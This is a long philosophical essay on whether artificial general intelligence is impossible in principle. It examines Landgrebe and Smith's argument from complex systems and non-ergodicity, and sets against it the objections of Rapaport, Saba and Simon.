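# Is Strong AI Impossible in Principle or Only Unproven? Impossibility Arguments and Kant's Claim That Nature Follows Unknown Rules

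## What is said to be impossible, and in which sense

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that handles the range of problems humans face at least about as well as humans do. People have proposed building one since the late 1940s, and others have argued for nearly as long that it can't be done. One of the most sweeping arguments against it is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), where Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The university's press office gave their message as "not by 2025, not ever" in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). Landgrebe and Smith's revised edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the same core argument.

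In a review with the same title as the book, Walid Saba (2022), an AI researcher then at Northeastern University, found most of the reasoning very convincing but did not accept the conclusion. Even if the mind lies beyond all known mathematics, somebody may yet discover the mathematics it needs, so the book's claim of "never" does not follow.

A good part of this dispute arises because the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "impossible", and some of it comes from how they use "AGI".

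### What would count as AGI

Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI that has intelligence equal to or greater than that of human beings, or that can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do. The second criterion is more useful in an argument, because observers can judge it by what a machine does without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, is one of the book's most detailed critics. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) contrasts AGI with narrow AI, such as a chess program that cannot solve algebra problems. He describes AGI as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated way. He also cites his colleague Stuart Shapiro's remark that human-level intelligence covers a range, since people differ a lot. A machine would only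 have to fall within that range.

A small change in the definition of AGI makes a large difference to what an impossibility argument has to show. A writer in The Hinternet, an online magazine, first argued against AGI defined as a system able to perform any intellectual task a human can do. After readers objected, the writer conceded that AGI's defenders would do better to speak of a system able to *learn* any such task. Such a system need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, as long as it could learn the language when it encountered it. A sceptic can refute the "perform" version with one human task that the machine in question cannot do, but refuting the "learn" version requires a task that no machine could ever learn, which is much harder to establish.

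At the other extreme, some people think AGI has already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* covers an argument that today's large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) offer better evidence of general intelligence than we usually ask of each other. If that is the right standard, the impossibility claim is false. Landgrebe and Smith instead ask for competence in the world humans live in, which good answers on a screen only partly demonstrate. But they also say that engineers will never match even the general cognitive performance of a crow, so a machine far short of AGI could prove them wrong.

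### Strong AI and the Chinese Room

"Strong AI" is an older term than "AGI" and originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how humans understand them. He had no objection to what he called "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Later writers, such as Saba, have treated "strong AI" and "AGI" as two names for the same thing.

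Searle asked whether a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood the short stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant without paying after his hamburger arrives burned, such a program could work out that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentions this. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, which he recognises only by shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, Searle concluded that running a program is never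 enough by itself for understanding.

Searle stipulates that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's, so the thought experiment cannot show that a machine would give worse ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* states the narrow conclusion that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding. Many critics dispute even this. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. Whoever is right, the outcome does not decide whether a machine could do a doctor's job or raise a child.

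Searle thought that machines can think. Brains are machines in his view, and an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. So AGI could exist even if strong AI, in Searle's sense, is false. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no computer will ever be conscious, and ask separately whether one could at least reproduce the behaviour that goes with consciousness. AGI, when defined by coping, depends on that behaviour.

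### Models, algorithms and Turing machines

Nearly all the arguments use the idea of a *model*, a simplified stand-in for something, such as a map of a city or an equation for the swing of a pendulum. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish describing a thing from explaining it and from predicting it. They say that plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages, but that predicting what the parrot does next requires a mathematical model of causes. Every model leaves things out. Rapaport, drawing on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, adds that it has to, because a model that kept every detail of the world would be too unwieldy to act on. Rapaport disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith about how much a model can leave out and still be good enough.

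An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions, such as those for long division, so explicit that anyone can follow it without using judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the *Turing machine*, that reduces following instructions to a few basic operations. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step the head reads the symbol in its square, and the table determines what symbol to write there, whether to move left or right, and which rule to use next. Something is *computable* if some Turing machine, given enough tape and time, would produce it after finitely many steps.

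The device looks hopelessly feeble, but nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that it could not carry out, and most mathematicians and computer scientists accept that there isn't one. Your laptop is far faster and much easier to use. It cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't. This is why Landgrebe and Smith are unimpressed by growth in memory and processing speed. Every AI that runs on a computer, they say, is a set of Turing-computable models that take an input and produce an output in a fixed way. They include systems that learn from data, because once training is over and engineers put the system to work, it too follows a settled procedure. (A chatbot that words its answer differently each time may look like an exception, but the variation comes from random numbers, and with the same numbers and the same internal settings the calculation gives the same answer.)

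In these terms, the two sides disagree about what is already known. Rapaport takes AI to be the investigation of how much of cognition is computable, and he regards the answer as open. Landgrebe and Smith think they already know that the computable part falls short of general intelligence.

### Technical, physical and mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible" early in their book. Something is *technically impossible* if nobody can do it with today's technology. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that produces more energy than it consumes. Such a judgment applies only to the technology of its time, in this case that of the book's first edition. Engineers can overturn it by building something, without anyone revising a law of nature or a theorem.

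Something is *physically impossible* if doing it would break a law of physics. The standard example is a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy by doing work forever with no source of energy. Better engineering would not help, and such a machine could work only if physicists were wrong about the law.

*Mathematical impossibility* means that a precisely stated problem can be proved to have no solution. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem, which asks for one algorithm that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. No such algorithm can exist, however powerful computers become. Landgrebe and Smith say they mainly use "impossible" in this sense.

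They also cite the n-body problem, the search for a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another. Mathematicians have ruled out one kind of solution, but astronomers still calculate where the planets will be by working forward in small steps. This example shows why it matters which kind of solution has been ruled out, since it may or may not be the kind anybody needs.

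Landgrebe and Smith choose the mathematical sense of "impossible" but then compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. The comparison is a bit odd, because they hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and since brains exist, no law of physics forbids general intelligence as such. In their view, the obstacle lies in what a mathematical model can capture of a "complex system", their term for a class of systems that includes the brain. Rapaport objects to the comparison for this reason. He thinks they have described something closer to a task so difficult that it might as well be impossible.

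### "Nobody knows how" and "there is no how"

Rapaport proposes his own distinction between two meanings of the claim that mathematicians cannot model complex systems. The *epistemic cannot* means that no currently known mathematical method can model them. This is a claim about present human knowledge, and it resembles technical impossibility but concerns mathematics instead of machinery. The *logical cannot* means that no method, known or unknown, could model them. A claim of this kind is about mathematics itself and needs a proof, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

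Ordinary English uses "cannot" for both senses, so it is easy to slide from one to the other. Landgrebe and Smith write that the complexity of such systems "goes beyond our mathematical modelling abilities". Rapaport rightly finds this ambiguous, since it could mean our abilities now or any abilities that anyone could ever have. A clearer case of the epistemic "cannot" is Erik Larson's 2021 book on what he calls the myth of AI, which Landgrebe and Smith discuss at some length. Larson maintains that no one has the slightest clue how to build an AGI, but he does not commit himself on whether somebody eventually will. Landgrebe and Smith want to make the stronger claim that nobody will.

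### Who has to prove what

An old geometry problem shows how an open question differs from a proven impossibility. Greek mathematicians looked for a way to draw a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a straightedge and a compass. In 1880, after some two thousand years of trying, nobody had proved that this was possible or that it was impossible, so the question was still open. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that pi is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Every length one can construct with those two tools, starting from a unit length, is the solution of such an equation, so the construction is impossible.

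The long run of failed attempts to square the circle had not proved it impossible, though it might reasonably have made people pessimistic. Lindemann's proof applies only to compass and straightedge, the tools named in the problem, and Archimedes had squared the circle long before with a spiral. Every impossibility proof covers only certain permitted methods, so anyone who uses one to argue that AGI is impossible has to show that those methods include everything engineers might try.

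The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says that AGI is possible needs to produce a working machine or a good argument that one could exist. The human brain shows that matter can be generally intelligent, but extending this to computers requires the further premise that what the brain does, or enough of it, is computable. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two AGI researchers quoted by Rapaport and by Landgrebe and Smith, wrote in 2007 that AGI appears quite possible "by all known science". Landgrebe and Smith reply that people in the field say such things because they have ignored the possibility of a mathematical obstacle, not because they have looked for one and ruled it out. The complaint is fair, since failing to notice an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, particularly if nobody was looking.

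Someone who claims only that no known method works has to survey the known methods, and a single working counterexample would refute the claim. Saba makes a weaker claim, that the question is still open, so he only has to find a gap in the proposed proof. His claim gives no reason to expect AGI soon, or at all.

"Never" is the hardest of these claims to establish because it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. No survey of existing methods, however thorough, can prove it. Landgrebe and Smith make this claim and say that they mean it in the mathematical sense, so they need an argument that covers every method a computer could run.

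## Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith try to deal with every possible program at once. They argue about the thing a program would have to copy, the human mind, and conclude that no program could copy it. The foreword to their first edition lays out the argument in steps. In slightly simpler words:

- A1. Building an AGI takes technology at least about as intelligent as people are.
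- A2. Engineers could get such technology only by writing software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system that produce our thought and behaviour.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts this behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
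- B4. So nobody can write software that emulates it.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

B2 and B3 imply that a predictive model of the human neurocognitive system is impossible. Under B1, emulation requires such a model, so emulation is impossible too (B4). Under A2, emulation is the only route to technology as intelligent as people, and under A1, AGI requires such technology, so C follows. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

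Even A1, which seems uncontroversial, has a small gap. It mentions only intelligence, so it doesn't cover a machine that meets the other half of Landgrebe and Smith's definition by coping as well as people do without anything like human intelligence. They would presumably answer that coping takes intelligence.

### The laws of physics and the perpetual motion machine

Landgrebe and Smith assume that the laws of physics hold for every complex system, and they regard mental events as physical events in the brain, so their argument doesn't depend on a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. But they deny that anyone can use those laws to work out what a complex system will do. A leaf falling from a tree obeys the laws of motion, but nobody can calculate where it will land.

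Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. A patent examiner who knows that energy is conserved can reject such a machine without studying its parts, and Landgrebe and Smith want B2 to rule out AGI in the same way. If B2 is true, nobody has to examine the latest neural network in detail to know that it won't lead to AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith also use the comparison to answer people who think mathematicians may find new ways to model complex systems. They reply that one could say the same about perpetual motion, since physicists might one day revise the laws of physics. They think the mathematical discovery would have to be more far-reaching than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus. It would also mean that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who according to them thought such an advance impossible, were wrong. "We are not holding our breath,"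 Smith told the University at Buffalo press office. But physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many experiments, and B2 has no comparable support, even if it describes more than the limits of today's mathematics.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, which follow strict rules, so that people can predict their behaviour almost exactly. A pocket calculator is a logic system. So, they say, is a nuclear reactor while it is working normally, but a reactor that gets out of control becomes a complex system. A system can be enormously complicated without being complex in their sense. For example, they classify a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers as a logic system.

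Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it has at least one of seven properties. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, goes through them in a Philosophie.ch review of their book.

Complex systems *evolve*, in that their parts come and go and new kinds of part appear. A high street loses its video shop and gains a phone repair shop, a trade that didn't exist when the street was built. Complex systems also have *element-dependent interactions*, so what happens depends on which parts are involved. In a company meeting, the remark that the figures look bad has a very different effect when the finance director makes it than when the intern does. Newton, by contrast, could treat all the planets alike, as masses with positions and velocities.

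*Force overlay* means that several basic forces of physics act together. Gravity pulls a raindrop down while electromagnetic forces between its molecules hold it in one piece. A *driven* system has a steady supply of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Soup keeps churning on a lit stove, but once taken off the heat it cools to room temperature and stays there.

A system is *context-dependent* when the boundary between it and its surroundings keeps changing. A slice of bread is part of your environment until you eat it, and then some of it becomes part of you. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Two pinballs launched with almost the same force may hit a bumper at slightly different points and end up on opposite sides of the table. A system is *non-ergodic* if, roughly, an average over many cases is a poor guide to what happens to one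 case over time.

B2 allows for some modelling of complex systems, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can have a *synoptic and adequate* model of one. A synoptic model covers the whole system, and an adequate one predicts it well enough for the engineering job at hand. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they describe a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather, and they think that machines can at best emulate the mind in the same partial way.

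B3 is easy to accept because a system needs only one of the properties to count as complex. The brain is driven, since it runs on a constant supply of oxygen and sugar. But the same definition makes B2 a very strong claim, because B2 then covers every system with even one of the properties. A pendulum clock seems to be driven too, since its falling weight keeps it moving, and clockmakers predict its behaviour very accurately.

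Simon uses "fully complex" only for systems with all seven properties. This makes B2 more believable, but B3 then needs evidence that the brain has all seven, and he isn't sure that it does. The amount of chaos in a healthy brain is debatable, and the brain may instead operate close to the boundary between order and chaos.

### A bet that grows on average and ruins the player

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) now call non-ergodicity the formal core of their argument. They explain it with an idealised bottle of water that has come completely to rest. If you followed one molecule for a very long time, the fraction of that time it spent in the top half of the bottle would equal the share of all the molecules in the top half at any single moment. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that these two averages agree in any ergodic system, which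 is, roughly, one whose possible states don't divide into separate regions that it can never leave. Landgrebe and Smith say that if you heat or shake the bottle, the molecules no longer behave ergodically.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet from a 2019 article on economics by Ole Peters. In each round, a player stakes all his wealth on a fair coin toss. Heads increases his wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

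With many players, about half multiply their money by 1.5 in a given round and about half by 0.6. The average is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so their average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one player who keeps playing will get about as many heads as tails, and a head and a tail multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. He loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

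Suppose every player starts with $100. After two rounds there are four equally likely outcomes: $225 for two heads, $90 for a head and a tail in either order, and $36 for two tails. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and has about a 14% chance of getting them. A few very lucky outcomes account for nearly all of the average.

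Following Peters, *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) interprets this kind of average as the result of pooling and sharing among many. If a large group of players pooled their winnings after each round and divided them equally, everyone really would get about 5% richer each time. A player on his own cannot share with the luckier versions of himself.

The bet is non-ergodic, but it has an exact model. After n rounds with h heads, a player who started with $100 has 100 × 1.5ʰ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ʰ dollars, and anyone can calculate the chance of getting h heads in n tosses. The model gives the right odds for every possible outcome, though it can't predict the next toss, and those odds are enough to run the game or to decide not to play.

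The bet is a problem for B2 because it has one of the seven properties, which makes it a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's own rule, yet it has a synoptic and adequate model. Either B2 is false, or a single property is not enough to make a system complex in the sense that B2 needs. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this and add that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". In their view, the bet still has the recurrent patterns that real complex systems lack. It does indeed use the same coin and the same payoffs in every round, and it does not show that brains are easy to model. But if brains are hard to model because their rules keep changing, then non-ergodicity is not the obstacle, and Landgrebe and Smith have to show that the changes follow no pattern that a model could include.

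Under their definition, whether a system is non-ergodic also depends on what one measures. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the factor by which it changes each round is ergodic. That factor is 1.5 half the time and 0.6 half the time, whether you watch one long game or a thousand players in a single round. Someone studying the bet can therefore calculate the wealth from the factor. It is unknown whether a similar ergodic quantity underlies human behaviour.

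Their argument about machine learning has the same problem. A learning program adjusts itself until its average error on a set of training examples is small. This average is a good estimate of its future errors only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes break this condition, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. But the coin in the bet never changes, so a program that learned the odds from past rounds would be right about future ones. A change in the process removes the guarantee, and a process can be non-ergodic without changing in that way. Even without a guarantee, a program may perform well on new cases, just as a doctor who trained in Leeds may do well in Lagos.

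Theorems published in 1989 show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network should be able to approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity of networks to represent functions is not the obstacle. They object that the theorems don't show how to find the right network from limited data, and that the theorems assume one fixed function, whereas people constantly meet new kinds of situations.

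### Why no sample can represent open conversation

Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument in most detail to language. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they maintain that an AGI would have to be able to talk with people about anything, without people making special allowances for it. Even a robot that only carries goods should react when somebody shouts a warning. If no machine can master open conversation, there can be no AGI.

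Landgrebe and Smith agree that machine learning works well when people do much the same thing over and over. Millions of email users move messages to the spam folder, and a program can learn from these decisions to predict the next one. It may also work for booking a haircut or a hotel room. But in open conversation, they argue, what people say depends on who they are, what they want, what they have said to each other and what is going on around them. All of this keeps changing, so there is no stable distribution to sample from. The number of possible conversations is also immense. If each turn allowed only a thousand sensible replies, four turns would give a trillion conversations.

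A transcript also leaves out much of what a learner would need, because it records what the speakers said but not how they understood each other. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of pauses. If your friend stops talking for five seconds, she may have finished, be upset, or just be looking at her phone. A silence that is normal at a remembrance dinner would be odd at a cocktail party. People interpret pauses using a lifetime's experience and an idea of what they want from the conversation, both of which machines lack, according to Landgrebe and Smith.

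This is a good description of why conversation is hard. I isn't a proof that no sample will do.

The number of possibilities can't be the obstacle, because programs beat the best human players at Go, which has far more possible games than anyone could ever play. Landgrebe and Smith's explanation is that a computer can work out who is winning at Go, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn what works, but it can't work out who has "won" a conversation. This argument is better than the one from numbers, but it applies to only one method of training. A learner could generalize from a sample of human talk without any score if the sample contained enough of the regularities in how people talk. Children learn to talk from a tiny sample of their language. Rapaport asks why an AI couldn't do what we do, unless we have some mysterious ability that machines must lack. Landgrebe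 and Smith would point to intentions and experience, but that argument depends on what machines are rather than on the size of the sample.

Landgrebe and Smith also exaggerate how lawless conversation is. They call every utterance "erratic" and compare it to the decay of an atomic nucleus, which doesn't depend on earlier events. But if you ask someone the time, the answer is usually about the time. Radioactive decay is also a surprising comparison because, although nobody can tell when a particular atom will decay, physicists can predict very accurately how many atoms in a large lump will do so. Landgrebe and Smith mention decay in the same paper as something that differential equations describe well. Chatbots trained on huge samples of human writing have since become the obvious test case for the whole claim.

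### Is emulation the only way?

B1, B2 and B3 rule out AGI only if A2 is also true. Rapaport attacks A2 by distinguishing simulation from emulation. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both get 56 when they multiply seven by eight, but the child remembers a times table and the calculator manipulates binary digits. In Rapaport's terms, the calculator *simulates* the child's arithmetic because it gets the same results, regardless of method. To *emulate* it, the calculator would have to use the same method. He thinks most AI researchers aim only for simulation. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

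It is unclear how strong a claim A2 is. Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as one thing's imitation of another's behaviour. If emulation means only this, A2 is nearly trivial, since an AGI would have to behave intelligently. But B1 is then doubtful, because a machine might behave intelligently without anyone having a model that predicts human behaviour. If emulation instead means reproducing what goes on inside the brain, B1 is easier to believe, but A2 is doubtful. The argument is sound only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "emulation".

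Landgrebe and Smith come closest to defending A2 in the 2019 paper when they warn against thinking about intelligence apart from human beings. They object that Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments would make a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons intelligent, since it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it only gives a reason to measure machines against people. A machine can meet a human standard without working as a human does, just as a car can match a horse's speed without having legs.

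Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for a perfect copy of the mind when a rough one would do. He points out that people miss puns, react badly in emergencies and crash their cars, and that an AGI would only have to do about as well. Landgrebe and Smith reply that perfection plays no part in their argument and that Rapaport is the one fascinated by it, having used the word in some form 33 times. They say they are claiming that our mathematics isn't good enough to model any complex system, even a parrot that finds food in an unfamiliar situation. They add that we have no idea how to emulate the mind at any level of exactness.

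Landgrebe and Smith are right that none of the steps from A1 to C mentions perfection, and that an "adequate" model only has to be good enough for its purpose. But Rapaport has textual evidence that they demand perfection. He quotes their book, where they say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks. In another passage, about self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. If they give up this demand, they have to explain how good a model must be and why no machine will ever have one that good. They accept that partial models exist, and partial models can improve, as weather forecasts have in recent decades.

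Simon uses hurricanes to make a related objection. It may be impossible to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach the coast, but scientists can build a computer model that behaves the way hurricanes in general do. Similarly, someone who wants to live on as a computer program may need an exact copy of their own mind, but an AGI only has to be a new example of an intelligent system. So even if complex systems can't be copied exactly, that might be a problem for mind uploading but not for AGI.

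Simon suggests that Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that only a complex system can match human intelligence. But he sees no clear reason why a computer couldn't run one. In John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and a few simple rules produce intricate patterns that grow, move and collide. A neural network changes throughout training and can get stuck in one region of its possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system may produce output that resembles a complex system's without being a complex system itself. That may be true, but one of their own criteria for AGI is coping with the world, and the output is what matters for that.

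Another version of the argument concerns the machine's environment. It holds that people cope with complex systems such as storms and stock markets, but that a computer could do so only if it had synoptic and adequate models of them. Simon replies that people have no such models either. They get through hurricanes using imperfect forecasts, the best of which come from computers. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument as Simon states it is flawed, but deny making it in their book. In 2026, however, their central argument was the similar claim that nobody will ever have the models a machine would need to think and act in open-ended, non-ergodic environments. They also say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so they need to explain why a machine would need a mathematical model to handle what a brain can handle without one.

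### The second edition and the physics of the brain

According to the publisher's description of the 2025 edition, Landgrebe and Smith now apply the argument to large language models such as ChatGPT. They have added a discussion of practical intelligence, which is knowing *how* to do something, such as ride a bicycle, rather than knowing *that* something is true. They argue that "AI ethics" is really the ethics of how people use AI, and they reject the idea that we might be living in a computer simulation.

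Landgrebe and Smith also argue from practical intelligence. They claim that it works below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever provide the data to train a machine in it. The second claim is bold, since engineers can record how people move and what they do without asking them to explain it.

In the new edition, according to its chapter list, Landgrebe and Smith have also put a chapter on the status of physics before the two on complex systems and their models. It supports their answer to a simple objection: the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, so a computer can in principle simulate a brain. The claim about simulation goes back to the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that perfectly simulating quantum systems would require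 a quantum computer.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and, citing the new chapter, that modern physics doesn't support it. They also point out that simulating a brain would require the equations and exact starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can measure all that. Even an exact simulation, they add, would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict what an open environment will do.

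The remark about a single course of events doesn't help Landgrebe and Smith much. A human life is also a single course of events, and an exact simulation of a person who copes would presumably cope too. The measurement problem is serious for anyone trying to copy a particular brain, but building an intelligent machine doesn't require knowing where every particle in anyone's head is. They also make a large concession in their reply. They say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows its dynamics, only that nobody can obtain the necessary models, which they describe as "in-practice unobtainability". The halting problem, their own example of mathematical impossibility, differs because it stays unsolvable even when the complete text of every program is available.

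## The reply that the mathematics may not have been found yet

The halting problem will stay unsolvable however much anyone learns, but Saba doubts that the same is true of modelling the mind. He accepts that minds keep changing, and that what they do alters the surroundings they must then respond to. In his example, engineers can train a self-driving car on today's traffic, but traffic will behave differently once thousands of such cars are on the road. He also accepts that no known mathematics captures systems of this kind. But he says that "never" is a very long time, and that mental processes may need mathematics that nobody has discovered yet.

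People have found mathematics for such loops before, at least for simple ones. When foxes multiply they eat more hares, and when hares become scarce the foxes starve. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down a pair of equations for two populations that affect each other in this way. The lack of such equations in 1900 did not show that biologists would never have them. A mind is vastly harder to model, though, and the equations are crude even as a description of foxes and hares.

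### "Existing", "known" and "available"

Rapaport makes the same objection from the book's wording. Landgrebe and Smith write that nobody can model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics". They say complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". They introduce their survey of modelling methods as a review of the models that are "available". All three phrases describe the present state of mathematics. In Rapaport's terms, Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical "cannot" but support it with the epistemic one.

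These adjectives change what support the sentences need, even though careful writers often add "known" out of caution. Deleting "known" requires the further premise that no other methods are possible, and Rapaport finds no argument for that premise in the book.

He also doubts that the book's survey covers everything already known. Landgrebe and Smith list three types of logic that a Turing machine can handle. Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, in which premises must bear on the conclusion. AI researchers at his and Smith's university have worked on relevance logic for about 40 years. The omission does little damage by itself, since nobody has suggested that relevance logic is the key to modelling a brain, but it shows how easily a list of all the options can miss some.

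Rapaport instead wants a proof like the one for the halting problem, in which mathematicians assume that the algorithm exists and derive a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith would have to specify which systems count as complex, what counts as a model and how accurate its predictions must be, and then show that having such a model leads to a contradiction. Their present definitions are too loose for this, because even a repeated bet on a coin toss counts as a complex system under them.

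Rapaport holds Landgrebe and Smith to a standard they chose themselves when they said that they meant "impossible" in the mathematical sense and gave the halting problem as their example. Scientists rule out many things, such as perpetual motion, without a mathematical proof, and Landgrebe and Smith could switch to this weaker sense of "impossible". They would then need the kind of evidence that supports a law of physics.

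### Errors that grow

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a logical argument when they say that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". He thinks this is about computing time, and compares it to problems that every known method takes impractically long to solve as they get larger. But Landgrebe and Smith seem more likely to mean the model's errors, which grow quickly in any chaotic system.

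A very simple rule shows how this works. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by 4, and is applied again to each result. Starting with 0.3 gives 0.84, then about 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. If the true starting number was 0.301, the measurement of 0.3 was off by a thousandth. After five steps the two sequences are still fairly close, at about 0.09 and 0.07, but after ten they are at about 0.04 and 0.62, and the forecast is worthless.

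On average the gap doubles at each step until it can't get much bigger. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so someone who knows the starting number to within a thousandth can predict roughly ten steps ahead, and someone who knows it to within a millionth can predict roughly twenty. Predicting each further ten steps requires measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely. No future mathematics will change that, because the growth of errors follows from the rule itself.

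So Landgrebe and Smith are right that some prediction problems will never go away, but the approximation is useful until the errors grow too large. In this example you also know the rule exactly, and you can use it to work out long-run facts, such as that the sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25 for almost every starting number. An excellent model of a chaotic system can therefore be useless for predicting a particular value far ahead and very good for describing long-run behaviour. For the growth of errors to count against AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligent behaviour depends on the kind of forecast that chaos ruins, and people manage without such forecasts.

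### Calculus, Feynman and Heisenberg

Landgrebe and Smith anticipated the objection about future mathematics. Rapaport quotes a passage in which they write, "Of course, mathematicians will make further discoveries of new types of models". But they add almost at once that modelling complex systems would take a major revolution, of a type "ruled out as impossible by leaders in the field".

They compare the missing mathematics to the calculus. Before Newton and Leibniz, nobody had a general method for dealing with continuously changing quantities, such as the speed of a falling stone. The missing mathematics may well have to be a greater advance, but the calculus is a strange comparison to use in support of "never", because somebody did invent it. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton could have argued in the same way that their subject was beyond mathematics, and that our hunter-gatherer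 ancestors could not even have imagined the invention. The invention of the calculus doesn't guarantee that the missing mathematics will be found. But if the required advance is like the calculus but bigger, that is a reason to expect a long wait, which is compatible with everything Saba says.

The "leaders in the field" are Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport rightly calls citing them an appeal to authority, though the opinion of two great physicists who knew the problem well is worth something. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) repeats a story that Heisenberg planned to ask God two questions, why relativity and why turbulence, and thought God would have an answer to the first. Even if the story is true, it shows how hard Heisenberg found turbulence, not what someone with different tools might do. Heisenberg died in 1976 and Feynman in 1988.

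Eminent people have been wrong about this sort of thing before. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever be able to find out what the stars are made of. Within thirty years astronomers were identifying the elements in stars from dark lines in the spectrum of their light. Comte knew that nobody could travel to a star to collect a sample, and he didn't think of a method that needed no sample. (For every Comte there may be several pessimists who turned out to be right, and whom nobody bothers to quote.)

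Landgrebe answers that no such mathematics is "even on the horizon". He told the University at Buffalo press office that anyone can check this by talking to mathematicians and physicists who work at the limits of their subjects. If they all agreed with him, that would be a good reason not to plan a company around the missing mathematics. It would be much weaker evidence about the next two hundred years, because people usually can't foresee a really new idea, and a mathematician who could describe one in any detail would already have part of it.

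All three answers support a forecast that the mathematics won't arrive soon. None of them rules it out.

### A limit in mathematics or in mathematicians?

Landgrebe and Smith give a more ambitious answer in a reply to their critics. They say that the restriction is grounded in the "(almost certainly biological) foundations of our mathematical skills" and is not a technical one. On this view, humans can describe and predict regularities, but mathematical models cannot capture anything irregular. In 2026, they similarly wrote that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes.

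This answer could at least justify the word "never". Dogs will never learn calculus, however much time they have, and it would be surprising if humans had no similar limits. If the mathematics of minds lies beyond those limits, Saba's future mathematician will never exist.

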